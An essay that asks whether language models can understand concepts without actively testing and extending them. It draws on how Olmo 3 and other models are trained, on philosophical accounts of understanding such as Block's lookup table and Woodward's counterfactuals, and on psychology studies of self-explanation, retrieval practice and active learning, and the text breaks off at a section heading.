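# Can language models understand concepts without actively testing and extending them?

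## The claim, and how language models learn

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text. ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants run on such models, and philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether the models understand the concepts they use. In *Sapience, understanding, and “AGI”* (2023), Seth Herd, whose background is in computational cognitive neuroscience, argued that people understand a concept by actively testing it against what they already know, finding where it fails to fit, and improving it. He wrote that understanding in this sense "is primarily a verb" and that the language models of 2023 did not do it, although they used concepts "remarkably effectively".

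Both claims can be true only if using a concept well differs from testing it. A system has functional understanding if it can use a concept correctly across varied and new cases, regardless of what it experiences or how it learnt. How far a system can get without testing anything is an open question. A model might use a concept well in familiar sentences but make mistakes when the wording or circumstances change. Robust understanding, which survives such changes and stays consistent across uses, may require more of the learner.

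### The platypus

Herd gives the example of a person who has just heard a description of the platypus and asks themselves whether they understand it. They may ask out of curiosity, to show that they followed the explanation, or because of some practical plan, and how much understanding is enough depends on the reason. They then imagine a platypus doing things. If they care about food or safety, they can picture hunting a platypus or being hunted by one. They soon find gaps, such as whether the animal is alive today or prehistoric, and whether it is huge or small. They can fill some gaps by guessing. For example, if the description included webbed feet, the animal probably swims.

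Imagining also reveals contradictions. Suppose the person has assumed that a platypus is enormous. They would surely have heard of a giant, poisonous, swimming animal already, so the assumption looks wrong. Or they picture a furred animal laying eggs, which conflicts with what they know about furred animals. They can then ask the speaker, look for more information, or change an assumption and imagine the scene again to see whether it fits better.

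The person should drop the assumption about size, which was their own mistake. But platypuses do lay eggs, so there the person has to revise their older belief about furred animals. A clash shows that something is wrong but not what, so the person has to ask another question or try something else to find out.

A person does most of this in their head, turning elsewhere only to ask the speaker or look for more information. A system that can only write text could therefore go through most of the same steps in writing. Herd noted that language models could already describe imagined scenes and judge whether statements agree with each other, at least in limited form. He thought they lacked anything to organise these abilities into a routine, and that a fixed script of prompts might do this. He was writing about models of GPT-4's generation, and developers have since changed how they train models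 in ways that are directly relevant to his description.

### How developers make and run a current model

The Olmo 3 models are a convenient example because their makers, at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, released the data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole training sequence.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that follows, then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) to make that token slightly more probable after the same text. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token, which is about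 0.69 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. If the text is "The platypus lays eggs" and the model gave "eggs" a low probability, the error and the correction are both large. Olmo 3 processed up to 5.9 trillion tokens this way. This learning is passive because the model neither chose nor influenced the text.

A model at this point, before any further training, is called a base model, though the boundary is less clear in practice. Olmo 3, for example, is called a base model only after its developers train it on another 100 billion tokens of selected material, heavy in mathematics and code, and put it through a shorter stage to get it used to long documents. The selected material includes example instructions and "thinking traces", or written-out reasoning.

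The model next learns to imitate example dialogues, called demonstrations. For a reasoning model, these examples include reasoning before the answer. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that another recent model's developers excluded every conversation without such reasoning when they trained its reasoning version. The Olmo 3 team then added pairs of answers to teach the model to prefer the better one in each pair. This is also passive learning, as long as the examples come from a source other than the model itself.

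In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model learns from its own attempts. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the environmental impact of Olmo 3, describes a generator that runs the model to produce attempts at a problem and a trainer that uses their scores to update the weights, making high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can come from checking the final answer to a mathematics problem or running the code written for a programming problem. The developers discarded problems that the model already solved too often, because it had too little to learn from them. About 105,000 problems remained for this stage, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

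All training after the base model is called post-training. It took about nine of the roughly 56 days needed to train the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model. Post-training probably accounts for a much larger share of recent progress than of training time, since developers increasingly look to it for improvements, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report.

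Companies with stronger models disclose less, but what they disclose fits the same outline. OpenAI lists pretraining and reinforcement learning among the sources of its model's abilities in *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 flagship. Anthropic says in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that the training data included text from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. So the familiar description of language models as systems that have only read what people wrote no longer fits the leading products.

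Once a model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed. The model produces one token at a time, and each new token depends on everything in the current input, including what the model has already written. This makes in-context learning possible, so a correction early in a conversation can change every later answer without changing the weights. Praising an answer in a chat doesn't change them either, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. One reason developers keep the weights fixed is that new training tends to overwrite old knowledge. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and first observed it in small networks more than 35 years ago. Another reason, according to IBM's Gabe Goodhart in the company's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, is that users trust a system that works the same way from one day to the next, and a model that kept learning could come to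 behave differently for different people.

### Four places where testing could occur

A model could test its concepts while it learns from text, during reinforcement learning, within a single task, or between tasks, provided the results last.

Pretraining includes a kind of test, since each prediction is compared with the token that actually follows. But a bad prediction about platypuses does not bring more text about them, and the model cannot ask questions. It can still learn the results of other people's testing. For example, zoologists argued for decades over whether the platypus lays eggs, and a model trained on their books learns the answer and some of the debate.

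During reinforcement learning, the model's attempts determine what feedback it gets, so the learning is active to that extent. But the developers still choose the problems and the scoring rule, whereas the person in Herd's example chose the question, decided what would count as a good enough answer, and noticed the gap without help. A model can become very good at solving problems that others set while doing little of this.

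Within a task, a reasoning model can write down the puzzle about fur and eggs and work on it before it answers. Commercial products now do this routinely. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, always reasons before answering, and users cannot turn the reasoning off, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). A base model can do some of this if prompted suitably, for instance with a few worked examples to continue. A model can use written reasoning to test its ideas, but it may use it for something else. In a later post, *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*, Herd argues that people catch their errors by monitoring and steering their own thinking, and that language models still seem to lack these metacognitive skills.

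Language models differ from people most between tasks. Someone who makes sense of the platypus today will still know about it next week, and can build on that knowledge when they hear of the echidna. According to Transformer, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in groups of neurons that overlap little, while the neocortex changes slowly. A current model, however, starts each new conversation with the same weights. Stored notes and long inputs can carry information forward, and Fable 5.2 accepts a million tokens at once. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), reports the hope that an input long enough to hold six months of work would make changes to the weights unnecessary.

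| Where testing could occur | Base model | Reasoning model of 2026 | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| While learning from text | Predictions meet correction; no choice of text | Same as the base model | Can stop, ask and look things up |
| During reinforcement learning | Absent | Present in part: own attempts, but developers set problems and scores | Learns from the results of own actions, and often sets the problem too |
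| Within one task | Possible in limited form, depending on the prompt | Possible at length, in written reasoning | Present |
| Between tasks, with lasting change | Absent | Normally absent; notes and long inputs can partly stand in | Present |

### Why success is hard to interpret

Suppose GPT-6 Astra applies some concept correctly in a hundred unfamiliar cases. It learnt from an enormous amount of text, it went through reinforcement learning, and it may have worked out each answer in writing during the test. Any of these could explain the result. The success would be good evidence that a machine can have functional understanding of that concept, but it could not show that passive learning was enough to produce the understanding.

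Using base models as a control can mislead in the other direction, because their answers can understate what they learned passively in pretraining. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions, and one task was to judge whether statements, including some with a negation, were true. Laubrock trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal states, and they recovered the truth of the statements at or near ceiling in every model. Several base models still answered poorly, and post-training repaired their answers. Those base models had the information after pretraining but did not use it when asked. Testing only the post-trained models would have credited pretraining with an ability that took further training to bring out.

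A difference between a base model and an assistant also doesn't have to come from trial and feedback. Laubrock also asked the models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Post-training made their answers worse, lowering d′ by 0.34 on average. This score measures how well a judge separates two classes, regardless of any general bias towards one answer. Laubrock had versions of two of the models from each stage of post-training, and in both the change happened during training on demonstrations, which is imitation.

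A base model learns passively, but if its training data include thinking traces written by a model that had been through reinforcement learning, it learns from a record of another system's trial and error. Research on reinforcement learning is also hard to interpret because, as Ettinger and colleagues point out, the leading open studies build on models whose makers have not disclosed their earlier training data. Where those data contained the test questions, spurious rewards raised scores as much as true ones, so the gain was little evidence of the feedback's value.

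Researchers can separate the effects of the training stages if they control all of them. The Olmo 3 team made a set of models, called RL-Zero, that go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no demonstrations or preference pairs in between. The team also checked that the reinforcement learning problems did not already occur in the earlier training data. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) instead varied only the amount of pretraining. It saved copies of a one-billion-parameter model at several points up to 200 billion tokens, then trained each copy on the same worked mathematics examples and with the same reinforcement learning. These are small models working in narrow subjects. Outsiders cannot run such experiments on the flagship models of November 2026, whose weights are private, so they can only infer what each stage contributes to those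 models.

Views of this evidence fall roughly into two camps. One holds that learning from enough text can give functional understanding, and that the human process is only one way of getting there. Its members can point to what the models already do. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on an article arguing that the machines Turing envisioned have arrived, and answering the objections that language models lack world models or agency. The other camp holds that robust understanding needs the active process. Some of its members think this is true by definition, so that no performance would count without it. Others think the process is necessary in practice, and expect a system without it to fail somewhere. John Wentworth, in *Insofar As I Think LLMs “Don’t Really Understand Things”, What Do I Mean By That?* (2025), starts only from a persistent sense that something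 is missing, which he thinks would remain even if all his explanations of it were wrong.

Herd takes a position between the camps. He reserves the everyday word "understanding" for the process, and says the language models of 2023 lacked it. But he thinks there are probably other paths to adequate functional understanding, and he does not claim that a model without the process must use its concepts badly. He bets that a model that gained the process would become much more capable.

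## What functional understanding means and whether its history matters

In a 2022 survey of 480 researchers who work on language processing, 51% thought a model trained only on text could "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense" and 49% thought it never could (Mitchell and Krakauer, *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, 2022). Two respondents on opposite sides could have expected the same behaviour from such a model and disagreed only about whether to call it understanding.

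Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), offer a way to tell these disagreements apart. They treat understanding as a relation between a system and the thing it understands, and distinguish several accounts of that relation. On an ability-based account, a system understands something if it performs well with it, for instance by making predictions or solving problems. On a model-based account, the system must have the right internal properties, such as a representation that preserves the thing's structure. A high test score is therefore part of understanding on an ability-based account, but only indirect evidence of it on a model-based one. Either account can add requirements about history (the ability or representation must have come about in the right way) or experience (the system must feel something).

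Chen and colleagues do not choose between the accounts. Functional understanding is defined by ability, so studying it already sets aside the requirement of experience. More argument is needed to show whether the requirement of history can be set aside too.

### Two systems that predict falling objects

Chen and colleagues invented two simple systems to show how the accounts differ. Each takes a number of seconds and returns the distance an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP has a table of observed distances. EQUATION calculates the distance from the formula d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. It returns 4.9 metres for one second and 19.6 metres for two. The formula ignores air resistance, which affects real measurements, so EQUATION can be less accurate than LOOK-UP for times in the table. On an imagined test, LOOK-UP answers 83% of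 the inputs correctly and EQUATION 76%.

If the relevant ability is just scoring well on this test, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better than EQUATION. But people who test AI systems usually also want to know how they handle questions that aren't on the test. Suppose someone asks about 2.5 seconds, which isn't in the table. LOOK-UP has no answer, while EQUATION gives 30.6 metres. An ability-based account that counts new cases therefore favours EQUATION, despite its lower score. The account still needs to cover how much EQUATION understands, because success with objects in a vacuum does not show an understanding of falling objects in general.

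A model-based account favours EQUATION even if both systems score the same, because only EQUATION represents how distance depends on time. But an internal representation may not guide behaviour, which is a problem for this account. If someone's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation but the person constantly misapplied it, most of us would hesitate to say that they understood the law.

If understanding requires a particular history, LOOK-UP can have a stronger case. If its entries are real measurements, they trace back directly to actual falling objects, air resistance included, though this supports only a narrow claim about those objects, not a claim to understand gravity. Chen and colleagues don't say where EQUATION came from. Its success suggests that real measurements shaped it at some point, which might support a broader claim. Requiring experience therefore doesn't readily distinguish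 the two systems.

Functional understanding involves handling new cases, so EQUATION has some understanding and LOOK-UP has none. But EQUATION's understanding is not robust, because its formula gives badly wrong results for a feather falling through air.

### What would happen if things were different

Chen and colleagues describe a more exact criterion proposed by the philosopher James Woodward, for whom seeing how things are connected means being able to answer "What if things had been different?" questions. EQUATION can answer some of these. If the fall had lasted twice as long, the object would have fallen four times as far. On the Moon, where g is about 1.6, it would have fallen only about 3.2 metres in two seconds. LOOK-UP cannot answer the question about the Moon because it has no entries for other values of g.

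But a formula alone does not meet the criterion, because answering questions about what would change also requires information about which quantities depend on which. Woodward's *Explanation* discusses a flagpole and its shadow. Given the angle of the sun, one can calculate the shadow's length from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow. But the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. Sawing a metre off the pole shortens the shadow, but no change to the shadow would shorten the pole. Similarly, one can rearrange EQUATION's formula to calculate g from a distance and a time, although the strength of gravity does not depend on how far something fell.

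Philosophers call accounts of this kind interventionist, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* treats them as one of three main approaches to causal explanation. Intervening means setting a variable oneself to see what follows. A system meets the criterion if it can say correctly what an intervention would do, whether or not it has ever carried one out. For example, an astronomer can say how the tides would change if the Moon were closer, although nobody has moved the Moon.

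### A table with nothing missing

LOOK-UP fails on 2.5 seconds only because its table has no entry for it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined a table covering every conversation that two people could type in an hour. Programmers list these conversations and keep those in which one side always replies sensibly. When someone types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It repeats the search after each new remark, matching the whole conversation so far. The machine could reply sensibly in any conversation for an hour, but Block thought it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it showed was that of its programmers.

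He was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. The example raises the same problem for functional understanding, which is also a matter of what a system can do.

One reply is that nobody could build the machine. By Block's rough estimate, there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour's conversation needs about 100 sentences. The table would therefore need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answered that this does not matter, because a claim about what intelligence is has to hold for any logically possible machine, including one that would not fit in our universe.

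Another reply is that a tester could beat the machine by talking for more than an hour. Block pointed out that people have limits too. Few could keep up a conversation for ninety years and none for five hundred, so a definition that required unlimited conversation would exclude humans.

A third comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, who held that intelligence has to avoid searches that grow exponentially with the length of the task. The definition could then require sensible replies without such growth. Block thought this conceded his point, because the definition would now include a condition on what happens inside the machine. He also doubted that the condition would exclude the right systems. People may only put off exponential growth for long enough to get by in practice, and if that is enough for intelligence, some version of his machine might do the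 same.

I find his answers convincing against a definition that mentions only behaviour.

Lookup-table examples do much less to weaken behaviour as evidence of understanding. No real computer can hold 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, so one that answers well over a very wide range of unfamiliar cases must be working out at least some of its answers. But a real system might rely on a mixture of stored answers and tricks. Block recognised this, and suggested that a machine that only had to do as well as most people might need relatively few stored conversations.

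Mitchell and Krakauer describe the case of BERT, an early language model trained to fill in missing words in text and then on labelled examples, with no reinforcement learning. BERT came close to human performance on a test of choosing the statement that fits an argument. Researchers then found that words such as "not" helped to predict the right choice. When they altered the test to remove these clues, BERT did little better than chance.

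The imaginary machine also raises a question about what counts as a new case, since a remark can be new to the tester and still match a line in the table. If a case is new to a system only when the system has no stored answer to it, the machine never handles a new case and so has no functional understanding, however good its conversation. On this reading, Block is right that one may have to look inside a system to judge it, but one need not know how the system learnt.

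Experiments can test whether language models resemble such a table. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) starts by assuming that they do and concludes that rejecting this assumption depends on studying how models learn and what happens inside them. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that look-up tables only give back what someone put in. Training, however, can lead a network to do more than store answers. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a network that learnt modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock, so 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network first memorised answers, then learnt a general method and dropped what it had memorised. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) argues that such findings bear on understanding only when combined with a theory of what understanding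 is.

### What a requirement of history asks for

Chen and colleagues illustrate the history requirement with a system that labels a picture "class 949". The label is about strawberries because the pictures people put in that class during training showed strawberries. Similarly, someone today can refer to Napoleon because they belong to a community of speakers whose use of the name leads back to him. Some philosophers think language models can refer to Napoleon in the same way, through the people who wrote their training text. Critics answer that to refer to things, a system also needs senses and movement, or an intention to communicate.

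History can matter even when it makes no difference to behaviour. Suppose an AI therapist has learnt about a patient called Alex from their conversations. Another person, Alex B., has never talked to the system, but is so similar to Alex that the same conversations with her would have left it in exactly the same state. It seems that the system understands Alex but not Alex B. The history determines whom the understanding is about, but doesn't make it any better, since the system would respond to both women in the same way.

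None of this requires the learner to have tested anything. Someone who has only listened to a zoologist describe the platypus has a causal link to platypuses through the zoologist, even if they never asked a question. A child can spend hours imagining what dragons would do and looking for contradictions, and still have no causal link to any dragon. Requiring active learning is therefore an additional claim that needs its own defence. Chen and colleagues know of no one who has developed even the causal-link requirement into a general account of understanding.

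Block does not provide that defence either. He says that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on its causes, but by causes he means the processes that produce the behaviour, not how the system acquired them. In a footnote, he adds that his machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident, rather than programmers, had produced it.

### The argument that testing is necessary by definition

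Anyone can decide to use the word "understanding" only for the process of testing and extending a concept. Herd's description of understanding as a verb comes close to this. The choice may suit everyday speech, but it gives no reason to expect that a model without the process will make mistakes. A more ambitious argument has to say why testing matters. It could go like this:

1. A system understands a concept only if its grasp of the concept is its own, and not an echo of someone else's.
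2. A system's grasp of a concept is its own only if the system acquired it by testing and extending the concept.
3. A model trained only to predict text has not tested or extended its concepts.
4. Therefore, such a model does not understand its concepts, however well it uses them.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise.

Block offers good support for the idea that repeating other people's intelligent responses is not enough for understanding. He describes a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones appears to play brilliantly, but his games are no evidence of his own intelligence.

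The claim about text-trained models is less secure. The corrections in pretraining, or a base model's written checks, may count as testing a concept, depending on how much of the human process testing must include. The claim also does not cover current reasoning models.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that understanding is one's own only if one acquired it by testing, and the chess example does not support that claim. Jones needs the other grandmaster's moves, but a player who had learnt everything from books and could then beat grandmasters alone would not be echoing anyone. Block himself denied that a machine's intelligence always belongs to its programmers. He thought that if they gave it general means of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own even if our parents did much to produce it.

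### The copied model

Suppose a model learns about platypuses by testing, much as the person in Herd's example did, and corrects its mistake about their size. Its weights change as it learns, and the developers then copy the final weights to another computer. The copy has never tested or revised anything, but given the same input and the same random choices, it produces the same output as the original. It therefore gives the same answers about what would happen if things were different and catches the same contradictions.

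If a system can gain its own understanding only through testing, the original understands platypuses and the copy does not. But nobody could detect this difference in the two systems' behaviour or weights, and someone who needed advice on keeping a platypus would have no reason to prefer the original. On both the ability-based and the model-based accounts, the two understand platypuses equally well. Companies routinely make such copies when they run the same weights on many computers at once.

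A defender of the argument can reply that the copy inherited the original's testing. Its weights have their present values because the original made mistakes and corrected them. This is reasonable, but if testing by another system counts, then the zoologists' testing also counts for a model trained on their books. Chen and colleagues mention an intermediate case, distillation, in which developers use a large "teacher" model to train a smaller "student". They ask whether the student understands less because its connection to the world is less direct. Copying weights passes on everything the original learnt, but distillation and training on books may lose some of what was learnt, and researchers would have to measure how much.

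The defender could instead argue that history matters for its own sake. It does matter for credit, since the original discovered its mistake about size and the copy did not. But a student can fully understand a proof of Pythagoras' theorem without deserving credit for finding it.

The copy meets the causal-history requirement that Chen and colleagues describe, because its weights trace back through the original to real platypuses, whereas identical weights formed by chance would not. Someone who accepts this requirement could therefore deny that the accidental model understands platypuses while allowing that the copy does. Neither system has tested anything, so testing can't explain the difference between them.

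### Having tested and being able to test

The copy has never tested its concept of a platypus, but it could start at any moment. Mitchell and Krakauer say that people's mental models enable them, among other things, to test hypotheses by intervening in the world. On this description, understanding makes testing possible, whether or not testing also helped produce the understanding.

Functional understanding includes this ability only if using a concept correctly takes more than giving right answers. It might also require recognising where the concept stops applying, noticing when two beliefs conflict, and correcting what is wrong. Even very simple systems can have some of these abilities without the others. EQUATION returns 44.1 metres for a three-second fall whether the object is a stone or a feather, and gives no sign that the answer is wrong for the feather. LOOK-UP handles new cases much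 worse, but a programmer could easily make it report missing entries, even though it couldn't fill them in.

The platypus example supports the broader meaning, because someone who never notices the conflict between fur and eggs will keep giving inconsistent answers. If functional understanding includes noticing and repairing one's own gaps, a system that cannot do so lacks part of it by definition. The definition does not specify how a system gets this ability. A copy of a system with the ability has it from the start, while another model might learn it from text in which people catch their own mistakes, or through reinforcement learning.

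A system may also have the ability without using it. Block distinguishes a disposition, which is what a system will do in response to some input, from a capacity, which may also depend on internal conditions. Someone pretending to be stupid still has the capacity to answer intelligently. Similarly, a model may be able to find a contradiction in its answer but look for one only when asked. So it matters which system one is judging, as Chen and colleagues stress. A model with a script that tells it to check its answers may have an understanding that the model alone lacks.

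### Testing as a practical necessity

If testing a concept is part of the definition of understanding it, no experiment can count against the claim that testing is necessary, because a system that used every concept perfectly but had never tested one would still not understand them. If testing is necessary only in practice, such a system would understand them, and the claim is that nobody will produce one. A model's mistakes are relevant only to the practical claim. Anyone who cites them to support the definition should say whether a model without mistakes would change their mind.

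A copy of a robust model is also robust, even though the copy has done no testing. The practical claim must therefore be limited to systems that have done no testing and have not inherited weights from a model that has. The claim is that such systems cannot reach robust understanding by learning only from records of other people's testing.

A single passive learner that robustly understood a concept would refute the claim that understanding that concept requires active testing. The learner would need to cope with new wording and unfamiliar circumstances, answer questions about what would happen if things were different, and avoid contradicting itself. Failures are weaker evidence, since a larger model or one trained on better text might succeed. They would be stronger evidence if they persisted as passive learning increased but disappeared once researchers let the learner test its ideas.

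Researchers would also have to check whether an active learner did better only because it received better information. They could give a passive learner exactly the evidence that the active learner had chosen. The passive learner would do equally well if the advantage came only from the evidence, which someone else could have selected, and worse if choosing the evidence also helped. For language models, researchers would also need to compare answers with and without written reasoning, because a model that learnt passively might still test its ideas while answering.

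## What human learners gain from testing and choosing for themselves

The claim that robust understanding requires testing ideas in practice gets much of its appeal from human learners. Students who question what they read seem to understand it better than students who only read it. But in research on teaching, "active learning" can mean almost anything other than listening to a lecture. *The Effect of Passive and Active Education Methods Applied in Repetition Activities* cites a review of 225 studies in which active teaching raised science students' exam results by about 6%, but this average doesn't show which activity helped. The paper also cites a critic who objected to sorting all teaching into active or passive.

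The person wondering about the platypus explained to themselves how the animal might live, recalled what they knew about furred animals, and chose what to ask next. Explaining and recalling use information the person already has, whereas asking can bring in new information. Psychologists have studied these three activities separately.

### Explaining to oneself

Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994), in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, gave 24 eighth-grade students a 101-sentence textbook passage about blood circulation. Fourteen had to explain each sentence to themselves before going on. The other ten read the passage twice. All took tests before and after, and the hardest questions went beyond what the text stated. One question was how a snake bite on the ankle can kill quickly if the venom paralyses muscles. To answer it, a student has to realise that the same blood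 circulates through the whole body, so the venom doesn't stay in the leg.

The explainers' scores rose by 32 percentage points and the readers' by 22. On the two hardest kinds of question, the explainers gained 22.6 points and the readers 12.5. One explainer had believed that blood goes straight from the lungs to the rest of the body. When he read that it returns to the heart first, he put this into his own words and corrected his belief. The person in the platypus example similarly dropped the idea that the animal was enormous.

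About a quarter of the explanations were wrong, but this did not seem to hold the students back. Chi and colleagues suggest that stating a wrong idea gives a student a chance to notice when a later sentence in the text contradicts it. This works only if the text is right, so the students were checking their ideas against other people's knowledge.

The comparison between the groups has two weaknesses. Chi and colleagues wanted the groups to spend roughly equal time on the text, but the explainers took 2 hours 5 minutes on average and the readers 1 hour 6 minutes. At 22 points in the passage, the experimenter also asked the explainers what a part of the system was for, and many of the hardest questions depended on knowing this. Extra time and useful hints may account for some of the difference. But later experiments have mostly found a benefit too. Across 69 comparisons in a 2018 meta-analysis,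 the average gain was about 0.55 standard deviations, enough to move an average student past roughly 70% of a group not prompted to explain.

Explaining an idea doesn't always lead a person to compare it with their other ideas. Chi and colleagues describe another researcher's interview with a student who had read about blood clots and could explain that platelets form a scab over a cut. When asked for his own theory, the student said that the cut vessel dies and the heart stops sending blood to it until it heals. He could give both explanations in full without using either to correct the other. Chi and colleagues think that small, partial explanations, made sentence by sentence, are more likely to expose such conflicts.

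### Learning without new observations

The explainers and the readers saw the same sentences, so the explainers' extra knowledge did not come from extra facts in the text. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo calls this kind of gain "learning by thinking". In *Learning by Thinking in Natural and Artificial Minds* (2024), she counts explaining, imagining what would happen, drawing analogies and reasoning as examples. In each case, if the conclusion follows from what someone already knows, it is hard to see what they learn by reaching it.

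Part of the answer is that people can have information without having it in a form they can use. Galileo gave an example. If heavy stones fall faster than light ones, a light stone tied to a heavy one should hold it back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. Anyone who believed that heavy stones fall faster already had all the information they needed to find this contradiction without dropping a stone.

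Some learning by thinking is less secure. *The Content of Self-Explanations*, a study of students learning from worked examples, identifies two sources of their explanations. Some students apply a principle they read earlier to the current step. If the principle is true and they apply it properly, the result is true. Students also generalise from a step to a rule that the text never gave, and that rule can be wrong.

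In a 2010 study by Joseph Williams and Lombrozo, participants who explained why invented robots belonged to one group or another were more likely to discover a subtle feature that sorted all of them correctly. But in a 2013 study with Bob Rehder, they found that explaining could make learning worse when no simple rule covered every case. People kept looking for a pattern when they would have done better to memorise the exceptions. So people can work out what follows from their beliefs by thinking, but thinking can't guarantee that a new guess about the world is correct.

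### Recalling from memory

In *Retrieval Practice Produces More Learning than Elaborative Studying with Concept Mapping*, Karpicke and Blunt (2011) had 80 undergraduates study a short text about sea otters. One group read it once and another read it four times. A third group read it and then drew a concept map, a diagram linking the ideas, with the text in front of them. The fourth group read it, wrote down everything they could remember, and then repeated both steps. The mapping and recall groups spent the same amount of time.

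A week later, the recall group scored 67% on a test and the mapping group 45%. Recall also helped with questions that required students to connect several ideas, so it did more than help them memorize individual sentences. In a second experiment, 120 students used both methods on different texts, and 101 of them did better after recall. The advantage remained when the final test was to draw a concept map from memory, even though that task was more like the mapping practice.

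Adesope and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from many more experiments. In their meta-analysis, *Rethinking the Use of Tests* (2017), practice tests beat rereading by about half a standard deviation.

Drawing a concept map is an active task, but in Karpicke and Blunt's first experiment it was not significantly better than further reading. Karpicke and Blunt think that recall helps because reconstructing an idea makes it easier to pick out from similar ideas later. If so, the benefit depends on how human memory works. Students forget much of a text within a week, and recalling it slows the forgetting.

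The students did not notice the benefit. In the second experiment, 90 of the 120 predicted that mapping would work at least as well as recall. People can therefore gain a lot from testing themselves and still be poor judges of when they need to do it.

### Choosing what to observe

Learners can get better evidence by choosing what to test. Suppose television antennas range in size from 0 to 600, and those above some unknown size receive channel 2 while the rest receive channel 1. A learner who can choose starts with an antenna of size 300. If it receives channel 1, the boundary lies above 300, so the learner tries 450 next. Each choice halves the range where the boundary could be, and after five choices the range is about 19 units wide. After five random antennas, it would be about 171 units wide on average, and narrowing it to 19 would take about 62 random antennas.

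Psychologists use a yoked design to separate the benefit of seeing better examples from the benefit of choosing them. Each passive learner receives exactly the examples that an active partner chose, in the same order.

*Is it better to select or to receive?* (Markant and Gureckis, 2014) used this design with antennas that varied in size and angle. Some participants designed each antenna and then saw which channel it received. Others saw random antennas, and yoked participants saw the antennas that someone else had designed. When only size or only angle mattered, people who designed their own antennas did better than people who saw random ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. When the channel depended on a combination of size and angle, designing the antennas gave no advantage. Yoked participants did not benefit from seeing the antennas that others had designed.

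MacDonald and Frank (2016) repeated the experiment online in *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?* and found a larger advantage for active learners on the simple rule, 0.73 standard deviations. The active learners also did better than yoked learners who had seen the same examples. Choosing helped with the combined rule too, as it had in an earlier experiment with 180 students in *Category Learning Through Active Sampling* (Markant and Gureckis, 2010). The evidence is therefore consistent for simple rules and mixed for harder ones.

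Markant and Gureckis argue that the same antennas can teach one person more than another because people choose examples to test their own current idea, and someone with a different idea may learn little from them. Suppose the active learner suspects that size matters and keeps changing it while leaving the angle alone. A yoked partner who thinks the angle matters gets almost no test of that idea. The 2010 results fit this explanation. The examples tended to lie closer to where active learners seemed to think the boundary was than to where yoked learners seemed to think it was. For the simple rule, there was even a hint that yoked learners who received the objectively best examples did worst.

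Attention may explain other benefits of control. In many memory experiments, people only have to remember objects, so they have no theory to test. *Active navigation enhances children's spatial but not episodic memory* reports that adults in such experiments consistently recognised objects better if they had controlled the order and timing of study, and that children showed the same advantage from about age five. Control may simply let people look when they are ready. *Attention Cueing and Activity Equally Reduce False Alarm Rate* supports this possibility. When people learned which sights and sounds went together, telling them when to pay attention reduced one kind of error, false alarms, as much as acting did.

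### Held and Hein's kittens

In the best-known yoked experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) raised pairs of kittens in the dark, except for daily sessions in a kind of carousel with striped walls. One kitten walked in a harness, and its movements carried the other around in a gondola, so both saw much the same things. The walking kittens later put out their paws as a surface approached and avoided an apparent drop, but their partners did not do so reliably.

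Held and Hein report that the passive kittens in this experiment, which people often cite as proof that perception needs action, behaved normally after two days of moving freely in the light. Later experiments left the cause of the kittens' initial failure in dispute. In 1970, Hein, Held and a colleague gave each kitten active experience with one eye and passive experience with the other. Each kitten could guide its movements properly only with the active eye, so general weakness or boredom is unlikely to explain the failure. But Richard Walk and colleagues reported in 1988 that kittens which could not walk about still learned to avoid a drop if they had interesting moving objects to watch. Walking may therefore be essential for some visual skills but help with others only by holding the kitten's attention.

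The two kittens also received slightly different information. Both saw the stripes move, but only the walking kitten could learn how the view changed with its own steps, which an animal needs to know to guide its paws. *Active Prospective Control Is Required for Effective Sensorimotor Learning* found something similar in people who learned to push a bead along winding paths. They had to steer it themselves, because passively following a movement by touch was not effective practice. These results are good evidence that learners need to act to acquire movement skills, but much weaker evidence that they need to act to acquire concepts such as "platypus", which someone can use without moving.

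### When learners choose badly

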